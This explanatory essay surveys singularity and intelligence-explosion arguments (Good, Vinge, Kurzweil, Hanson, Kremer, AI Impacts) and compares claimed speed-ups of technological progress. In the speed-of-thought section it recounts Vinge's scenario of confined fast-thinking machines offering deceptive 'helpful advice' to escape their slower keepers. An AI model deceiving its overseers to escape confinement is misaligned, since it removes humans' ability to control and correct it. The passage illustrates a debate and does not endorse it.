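# The Singularity as Discontinuous Change: Why Some Expect AI to Bring Gains Far Beyond Incremental Progress

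## What is meant by a singularity and by a discontinuous gain?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives technological change so large or so fast that earlier trends are no longer a guide to what comes next. For decades, the idea belonged mostly to science-fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians. Leaders of AI companies now apply the word to the present. ABC News reported one such claim in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok in October and published the speech as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He says it has begun because AI has started to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own.

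Whether Altman and Clark are right depends a good deal on what "singularity" means. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature. They include technology that improves itself, the arrival of minds far more intelligent than ours, a limit on how far ahead we can predict, and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.

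### Good's intelligence explosion

Most later versions of the argument rest on one made by the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

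Good does not explain why the machine could improve on itself, and not merely on human engineers. Chalmers (2010) fills this gap in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's reconstruction of the argument. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything humans can design. Since humans designed the machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor.

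Chalmers sets this out in three steps: human-level AI will come, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He allows decades for each of the last two steps, and all three are conditional on nothing preventing them, such as a war or a decision to stop. The argument also requires that intelligence can be compared between systems, which he admits a critic might deny.

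This argument implies that each machine would improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose each machine improved on its maker by half as much as the maker had improved on its own: 1%, then 0.5%, then 0.25%. The improvements would continue forever but total only about 2%. Good reaches a large gain mainly because his definition already requires a machine far beyond human ability. His only remark about how to get there was a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that nobody need build a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation, but the remark is important because it implies that human level is an arbitrary point on the scale, which machines would pass almost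 as soon as they reached it. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would.

### Vinge's singularity and the three schools

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create intelligence greater than human. He called that event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought it might come through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

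The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered a superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without one people would only get more technical riches than they could properly absorb. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

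The name has caused confusion because in mathematics a singularity is often a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Sandberg found few writers, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible, and he regretted that readers dismiss the whole subject as bad physics when they assume it involves infinite progress.

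A second source of confusion was that people were mixing three separate ideas together, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is associated with the school of accelerating change. Its central claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster now than it was five hundred years ago, and people who expect the coming decades to resemble the last few will underestimate how much changes. In the strong version, technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves closely enough for forecasters to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive.

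Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so minds better than human ones would make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move.

I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which argues that because intelligence produces technology, technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process accelerates until it reaches physical limits.

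Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone describes the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make that forecast, while the strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast is far too low, because better designers would have sped up progress long before then. The event horizon looks the least secure of the strong claims, since a chess novice who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that Deep Blue will win.

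### Size, speed and continuity

Much disagreement about the singularity comes from failing to distinguish how large a gain is, how fast it comes and whether it comes in a jump. For example, engineers might improve a tunnelling machine that bores one metre a day until it bores a kilometre a day. They could take fifty years, with the rate doubling about every five years, or growing roughly 15% a year. They could do it in one year along an equally smooth curve, with the rate growing roughly 14% a week. Or a new design could arrive overnight, so that the crew bores one metre on Monday and a kilometre on Tuesday. The gain is a thousandfold in all three cases. The first two differ only in speed, and only the third involves a jump.

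The accelerating-change view of the singularity requires large gains and, in its strong form, continuous ones. A follower of Kurzweil could accept gains that took fifty years, or one year if someone could have predicted their curve in advance, but an overnight jump would prove the forecasts wrong.

The event-horizon definition requires only a large gain in intelligence, however long it takes. A mind far beyond ours would qualify even if it had taken fifty years to build. Vinge expected great speed but did not make it part of the definition. In 2005 he distinguished a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, from a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than a hundred hours, and he counted both as singularities.

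An intelligence explosion must be both large and fast. It doesn't require a jump, because a chain reaction can build up through many small steps, so the one-year history would count as one.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last, from a "speed explosion", in which machines of the same intelligence run faster and faster. Either could happen without the other, since more intelligent machines could arrive at a steady pace and faster machines need not be more intelligent. Sandberg also distinguishes a takeoff that stays within one small group from one that spreads through the whole economy.

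### Linear, exponential and faster growth

Writers usually describe speed by the shape of a growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so its percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. In the table, three quantities start at 1. The linear one gains 1 every year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The super-exponential one doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second, grows eightfold in the third, and so on.

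| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | about 36 quadrillion |

After one year the three quantities are indistinguishable. The super-exponential quantity grows a thousandfold in four years, the exponential one in ten years and the linear one in about a thousand. Each follows a fixed rule throughout, so a gain can be enormous without any break in the pattern that produced it.

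Steady growth can also look like a jump. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. People are poor at noticing differences between systems that are all much less intelligent than themselves, so for a long time they see little progress. When the line crosses the narrow range of human ability, where they notice every difference, progress seems sudden.

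Singular growth is more extreme than anything in the table because it would reach infinity at a finite date if the pattern held. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells an example that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. The first doubling takes two years and leaves the researchers working twice as fast. The next therefore takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

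Ord is not sure anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. A model can describe a process well over many factors of ten and still fail before the point where it predicts an infinite value, just as an exponential curve describes the early spread of many things that later level off. Which curve a self-improving AI would follow depends on how much each round of improvement adds and how long it takes.

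### What counts as a discontinuity

In mathematics, a function is discontinuous if it jumps from one value to another without passing through the values between. Technology improves in separate steps, so by this definition every new AI model would be a discontinuity, even an unremarkable one, which makes the definition not much use here. Ord compares AI development to the howl of a microphone placed near a loudspeaker. When the two are thirty metres apart, the volume rises in steps, but each step lasts only about a tenth of a second and listeners often miss it. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

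The research group AI Impacts uses a more practical meaning. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have expected from past trends, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure that had been rising by 2 a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 would have taken a hundred years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of ten to a hundred years moderate and longer ones large.

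The result of this calculation depends on how often one measures. If the tunnelling machine's speed had been rising by 15% a year before the thousandfold gain, the overnight jump would be worth about fifty years of progress. The smooth one-year rise would be worth 49 years to an observer who measures once a year. An observer who measures every month would see a series of gains worth about four years each, none of them big enough to count as a discontinuity.

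The choice of trend matters at least as much. AI Impacts found eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships between 1637 and 1876 when it extended earlier progress as a straight line or an exponential, but none when it used a hyperbola, a curve that eventually outruns any exponential. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgement, with a straight line or an exponential as the default, and generally starts a new trend once faster growth has lasted for a couple of measurements. A claim that AI will bring a discontinuity therefore means very little unless its author specifies the measure and the trend.

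AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) points out that the self-improvement loop behind an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity by this definition, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. But if growth became fast enough soon enough, the people living through it would experience something much like a discontinuity.

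The same overlap appears in the wider debate. According to the forum essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, that debate has shifted from whether progress will be fast or slow to whether it will be continuous. The essay quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who takes the continuous side. He expects that before AI can make the world economy grow by 100% a year, less powerful AI will make it grow by something like 50% a year, probably some years earlier. An economy growing at 50% a year doubles in under two years, so most economists would consider even Christiano's continuous progress explosive.

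The claim in dispute is that advanced AI would bring one or more gains too large for anyone to predict from earlier trends. It therefore requires neither infinity nor a literal break in any curve. An overnight jump would confirm it, and so would a smooth curve that bent upwards so sharply that any projection from the earlier trend would have fallen far short. A thousandfold gain that arrived on schedule after fifty years would not, because people could have predicted it from the earlier trend.

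## How do commentators compare technology after a singularity with technology today?

Most people who expect a singularity offer a comparison rather than the measure and trend that a forecast of a jump needs. Some estimate how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year, and others estimate how fast the new machines would think. Others liken humanity to an army facing a far more modern one, or to animals trying to understand people. These comparisons differ by factors of up to a hundred thousand when put on a common scale, although they sound alike because they are all dramatic.

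### Years of progress

The best-known figure comes from *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), which predicted that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil assumed, from his charts of past inventions, that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end reproduces his figure. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the next 40 and the last 10,240, for a total of a little over 20,000. (If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.) Half of the progress comes in the final decade. The average rate over the century is 200 times the 2001 rate, but the rate starts at the 2001 level and ends about a thousand times higher.

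In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a smaller change. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring "a century in a decade", meaning that within about ten years the world would have technology that would otherwise have taken a hundred years to develop.

To show what a tenfold speed-up in technological progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a tenfold speed-up may be too low an estimate. In a scenario they call conservative, their basic model gives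 more than 300 years of progress in a decade, though they expect physical experiments and equipment to slow progress somewhat.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes field by field in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the twentieth century, so he thinks a compressed twenty-first might double it again, to 150.

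Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, he doubts the one-year case because experiments take time, and even very clever researchers have to repeat and revise them. That delay could use up most of a single year, whereas many projects could run in parallel over ten years. He also rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean.

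*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, asked about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that this argument was broadly correct, and that answer has changed little since 2016.

### What counts as a year of progress?

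These writers measure a year of progress in different ways. Kurzweil counts "paradigm shifts", or changes of basic method, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. Amodei counts major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks biologists make perhaps one a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse use total factor productivity, an economists' measure of how much output people get from a given amount of labour and capital. They count a 1.25% gain as a year of progress, because they take that to be its normal annual growth.

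Productivity is the easiest measure to calculate with. A century of growth at 1.25% a year multiplies it by about 3.5, and the conservative scenario multiplies it by about 50. Either increase would be extraordinary in a decade, but 3.5 is only about half an order of magnitude, and even 50 is less than two orders of magnitude.

Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress make little sense when measured as productivity growth, because the result depends mostly on whether the growth compounds. If productivity compounded at 1.25% a year, it would grow by a factor with 108 digits. If each year instead added the same fixed amount, which is closer to what "at today's rate" suggests, the gain would be about 250-fold. The choice of method matters little over a single century, when the two give factors of 3.5 and 2.25.

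The unit also affects whether Kurzweil has been right so far. He wrote in January 2001 that people would see a century of progress in 25 years, a period that ended in early 2026. In a talk published by Edge, he described this as four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. In a later essay, *Reinventing humanity*, he predicted 20 years of progress by 2014 and another 20 over the next seven years.

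Measured by productivity growth, Kurzweil's forecast failed. If growth had started at 1.25% in 2001 and doubled every decade, it would have reached 5% by 2021. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the rate stayed roughly constant between 1930 and 2020. The computing power used in notable AI training runs did grow about 4.5-fold a year from 2010, but that is one input to one technology, and Kurzweil's claim was about technology in general.

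### Nordmann's grandmother

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) doubted in *Singular Simplicity* that technology was accelerating. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the arrival of computers and the birth-control pill. He had also watched men walk on the moon, "with little to come of it".

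Believers in acceleration often show a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises sharply. Nordmann replied that the chart reflects the spread of capitalism, and that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as better technology.

Nordmann also argued that even if technology had accelerated, that would not justify extending the curve indefinitely or applying it to another field. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the trend and predicted that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. He pointed out that users had to concentrate very hard to send each bit, and that no trend line showed how to remove that limit.

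Critics can object that Nordmann chose which inventions to include in the comparison with his grandmother. One reader who commented under the article had shared Nordmann's impression, but when he tried listing what had changed since about 1957, the list became so long that he changed his mind. But Nordmann's point doesn't depend on the comparison, because the productivity estimates also show no general acceleration since 1930.

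The best reply, from the same reader, accepts this but argues that a history of acceleration would support the case for a singularity without being necessary to it, since the case depends on whether people can build AI that improves itself. Chalmers's definition, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, doesn't mention past trends either.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the steady rate of past progress in their own argument. The effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of progress stayed about the same. They infer that ideas get harder to find, and that progress has kept its pace only because more and more people have worked on it. If AI increased research effort much faster than human population growth ever could, progress should speed up, even though it hasn't before. They estimate that making a century of progress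 in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade.

Nordmann therefore has a good answer to Kurzweil but not to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who don't extend any historical curve of technological progress. His warning about generalizing from one field to another still applies to them. His example is a chip that takes many more measurements from a drop of blood. Doctors already have more measurements than they can use, so the chip will not do much for patients until other parts of medicine catch up.

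### Speed of thought

Other writers compare how fast minds run. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, imagined in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that machines would do engineering work about a million times faster than people. Yudkowsky opened a 1996 essay, which the blogger Laurel Papworth quotes, with the series of ever-shorter doublings that Solomonoff had described. Yudkowsky measured progress in "subjective years", or years as the machine experiences them.

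Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the raw processing power of the human brain in 2021. Had AI reached human level then and followed his series, its speed would have become infinite in 2025.

Vinge disputed Drexler's suggestion that people could keep superhuman machines safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoners would last about 32 seconds for the masters, and five years would pass in under three minutes.

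Vinge called a mind that is faster than a human's but otherwise similar "weakly superhuman", and he did not think speed mattered most. He doubted that a dog's mind running a million times faster would reach any human insight, even though it would experience a thousand years in under nine hours. He thought "strong superhumanity" would require a different kind of mind, which he found hard to describe.

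Kurzweil imagined scientists who were a million times more intelligent than today's and worked a million times faster, and concluded that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A century contains about 877,000 hours, so their speed alone accounts for the whole gain, and the estimate adds nothing for their greater intelligence. It also assumes that their laboratories would run a million times faster. Amodei is more careful. He assumes millions of copies of an AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but expects biology to advance only about ten times faster.

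### The comparisons on one scale

Sam Altman's 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* considered what would happen if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Vinge wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably come in the next century. Taken literally, that is a ten-thousandfold speed-up, though he surely meant it loosely.

| Comparison | What speeds up | Speed-up | Time for a century at today's rate |
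|---|---|---|---|
| A century in a decade | Technology in general | 10 | 10 years |
| The compressed 21st century | Biology and medicine | about 10 | about 10 years |
| More than 300 years in a decade | Technology in general | over 30 | about 3 years |
| A decade of research in a month | Research | 120 | 10 months |
| 20,000 years in a century | Technology, on average | 200 | 6 months |
| A million years in a century | Technology, on average | 10,000 | under 4 days |
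| A millionfold speed of thought | Thinking | 1,000,000 | 53 minutes |

Amodei and Kurzweil both talk about compressing a century of science, but they predict very different speeds. A cure that would otherwise be a century away would take about ten years in Amodei's future and, at the extreme, about an hour in Kurzweil's. Unlike the other rows, the last row measures how fast a machine thinks, and a machine that thinks for a million years might invent very little if it has to wait for a single experiment.

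### Gaps between societies

Some commentators illustrate the gap by comparing societies at different levels of technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that using superintelligence against older forces would be like sending a modern military against a nineteenth-century brigade with horses and bayonets. He also cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won with few losses. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what a gun could do when they saw Spanish ships arrive.

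These comparisons illustrate the size of a technological gap between societies rather than the speed of invention. Spain's large lead over the Aztecs in weapons came from thousands of years of separate development and didn't require anyone to invent quickly. Smallpox and large numbers of local allies, as well as better technology, helped Spain win.

Calculating a rate of progress from a technology gap requires knowing how long the gap took to open. Suppose one country's technology starts to advance at ten times the normal rate while its rival's continues as before. The leader gains nine years on the rival every year, so a 25-year gap, about the size of the one in the Gulf War, would take nearly three years to open. A 150-year gap, enough to leave the rival fighting with horses and bayonets, would take nearly 17 years. At two hundred times the normal rate, these gaps would take under seven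 weeks and about nine months, respectively.

For a lead of one or two years to become a gap of 20 to 30 years, the leader would have to speed up by a factor of about 11 to 31. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison therefore requires a speed-up roughly similar to those MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The comparison with horses and bayonets requires a much greater speed-up or a much longer lead. Both comparisons also require that the rival fails to copy or steal the new technology in the meantime.

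Drexler had a similar worry about nanotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson quotes him in *My Critique Of Drexler* as noting that competitors in nuclear weapons, satellites, computer chips and stealth aircraft typically reached each threshold years apart. If a new technology could spread as fast as digital media, a delay that long might leave one side hopelessly behind.

### Can anyone check incomprehensibility?

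In his most famous comparison, Vinge observed that science-fiction writers could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead but were now running into "an opaque wall across the future". Even interplanetary empires now seemed to belong to a time after humans, as galactic empires once had.

Vinge explained the singularity by comparing humans with animals. Animals can solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection does. People can simulate an action in their heads before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

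This argument is about speed and does not show that people would be unable to understand what the machines did. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and published comments from the 13 who responded. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he wanted a better critical examination than the usual wide-ranging conversations had produced. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. A creature that can think abstractly should be able to understand a much greater mind in general terms, even if slowly.

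In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. He still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the milder claim that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and "less knowable". He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition underneath.

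It's hard to see what could count against the strong claim, because if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody can say in advance what would prove the claim wrong. The milder claim could be tested by having forecasters make predictions about technology every year and checking whether their accuracy falls. Engineers could also record how often they can explain a machine's design once they have seen it. The two tests might give different results, because a mathematician may be able to follow every line of a proof they could never have predicted.

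Vinge also suggested signs to watch for, including that engineers would stop building the largest computer systems by strictly deterministic methods and turn to something more like biology. In ten or fifteen years, he thought, people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. This was a good guess, since engineers now train large neural networks instead of writing out their rules, and often cannot explain why a network gives a particular answer. That supports the milder claim only slightly, because people can still predict a good deal about what these systems will do.

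In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) told an audience that AI systems were likely to get better "a lot faster than people expect" and spoke of almost unimaginable choices ahead. But he also said it was time to plan for systems that might eventually build themselves. People can only plan for a future they partly understand, so Clark evidently thinks that some of what lies beyond a singularity can be foreseen.

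### How it would feel from the inside

A change that looks abrupt to a historian may feel gradual to the people living through it. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers separately how a singularity would look from outside and from inside. Altman argues in *The Gentle Singularity* that very large changes feel gradual from inside, because an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and people soon take each new wonder for granted. In his Edge talk, Kurzweil thought people who chose to remain purely biological would hardly notice the singularity, except that machines would seem to be looking after all their needs.

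MacAskill and Moorhouse are less comfortable with the idea. They point out that if every process in the world sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. But people would not think or learn any faster, so a tenfold speed-up would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

In their compressed century, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. If events sped up as much as research at Altman's rate of a decade in a month, the crisis would last under three hours. Political crises need not speed up in step with research, and Altman may be right that people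 would get used to a decade of research every year, but it is much harder to believe that they would find a decade every month gentle.

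## Has technology or growth ever jumped in this way before?

Economic growth has sped up greatly at least twice, after people began to farm and again after they began to industrialise. Individual technologies have also jumped ahead of their earlier trends, sometimes by more than a thousand years' worth of progress at once. Writers on AI use both kinds of change to judge how likely another is. The two should be treated separately, because an economy can start growing much faster without its size ever jumping.

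### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. Three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls growth modes, describe the estimates well: foraging, farming and industry. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, although brain size is not an economic quantity.

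| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 140 to 250 |

The last row comes from dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the earlier speed-ups, which gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson admits it is hard to see how this could happen, but says a similar forecast before either of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

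He estimates the date in a similar way. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted nine doublings of the economy in the foraging era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era. By that standard, a new mode is overdue. Brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, the next mode should arrive around 2075.

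These switches were sudden only compared with what came before. The move to farming took a few millennia and the move to industry a few centuries, but each took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Hanson calculates that if the next switch were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change. It might then grow a millionfold over the next two years.

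The two-week figure depends heavily on how Hanson joins the modes together. If x is the size of the old economy and y the size of the new one, his preferred formula for the total is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the parameter a is 1, the outputs of the two economies add up. Larger values make the switch between them sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. Hanson's best estimate is 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. His estimate for the switch to industry is 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming made each other more productive.

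When he simply added the modes instead, he needed four of them to fit the data. The extra mode doubles every 58 years and comes between farming and an industrial mode that doubles every 15 years. This version fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but growth speeds up by factors of about 270, 15 and 4 between its economic modes, which no longer follow the regular pattern in the table. The next doubling time could then be anything from 18 days to four years.

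The preferred version has also done worse at prediction. Hanson tested both versions on data that stopped in 1900. The simple sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. It grew 37-fold. The preferred version also puts the midpoint of the switch to industry in 2020, when growth should have been the average of the farming and industrial rates, or nearly 6% a year. In the years before the pandemic, the world economy grew 3% to 4% a year.

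### Kremer's accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer saw a single accelerating curve in much the same history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from two assumptions. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so a larger population, which has more potential inventors, improves technology faster. And for most of history technology limited population, because whenever people learned to produce more, their numbers grew until they were as poor as before. Together these imply that population should grow at a rate proportional to its size:

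growth rate = c × population

Using population estimates from one million BC to 1990, Kremer found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each extra billion people alive. This relationship predicts growth of 0.22% a year for the 425 million people alive in 1500, when the actual rate was about 0.25%, and 1.6% for the 3 billion alive in 1960, when the actual rate was 2.0%.

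Under this rule, each doubling of the population takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example of computing speed, so the curve would reach infinity at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion. Kremer attributes the failure to people having fewer children once they become rich enough. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has fallen since.

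Kremer's best evidence that more people produce more inventions is independent of the curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If Kremer is right, the larger regions should have been more advanced by the time Europeans arrived, and they were. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, where people had even lost the ability to make bone tools. Everyone on Flinders Island had died. Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to farmers.

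### Steps or a curve?

Hanson and Kremer disagree most clearly about the farming era. Hanson thinks the growth rate was steady for thousands of years, while Kremer thinks it rose with population. Kremer's own table supports Hanson here. World population doubled roughly every 980 years between 5000 BC and the year 1, rising from about 5 million to 170 million, and roughly every 950 years from then until 1600. If growth had followed Kremer's rule exactly from the year 1, population would have become infinite in the twelfth century.

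But the ancient figures are too weak to settle the matter. Kenneth Blaxter, a nutrition scientist, estimated the population in 5000 BC at about eight times the usual figure. If he was right, population doubled only about every 2,400 years before the year 1, and growth then sped up long before the Industrial Revolution, as Kremer would expect. Kremer also notes that the historians who compiled his data may have filled some gaps by assuming exponential growth, which would partly explain why growth looks steady. The evidence for the foraging mode is even weaker. Hanson relies on two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and he converts them into output by assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

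Hanson predicts the next transition between economic modes from only two earlier ones, or three if the growth of brains counts as a mode. Better data would not fix this shortage of cases.

Growth has not sped up recently. Hanson notes that it was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, and Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes it as roughly constant since 1900. This is a bigger problem for Kremer than for Hanson, who expects steady growth within a mode. Open Philanthropy replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. That is a fair reason not to rule out another acceleration, but it doesn't indicate when one might come.

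Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that nobody seriously disputes that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been far faster than anything before it, whether it shifted to a new mode or accelerated continuously. Much faster growth therefore can't be dismissed as unprecedented. However, we can't predict from two or three transitions whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or four years, or whether there will be another transition at all.

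### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers even more of history. *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004) describes it as a feature of evolution, in which each stage produces more capable methods that are used to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the last. Evolution created humans, humans created technology, and people now use technology to create better technology. Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer, on which the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

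Critics charge that he chose the milestones to fit, but he could have produced the same chart unintentionally, because people remember the recent past in more detail. A historian might for this reason list events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. Each gap is half as long as the one before, so history appears to accelerate toward the present. A historian using the same method in 1500 would have found history accelerating toward a climax in 1500.

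In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists of milestones, most compiled by other people, which showed much the same pattern. That weakens the charge that he picked the events himself, but the other compilers were also looking back from the present. Opponents who rely on lists of inventions, as Nordmann did, also have to choose what to include.

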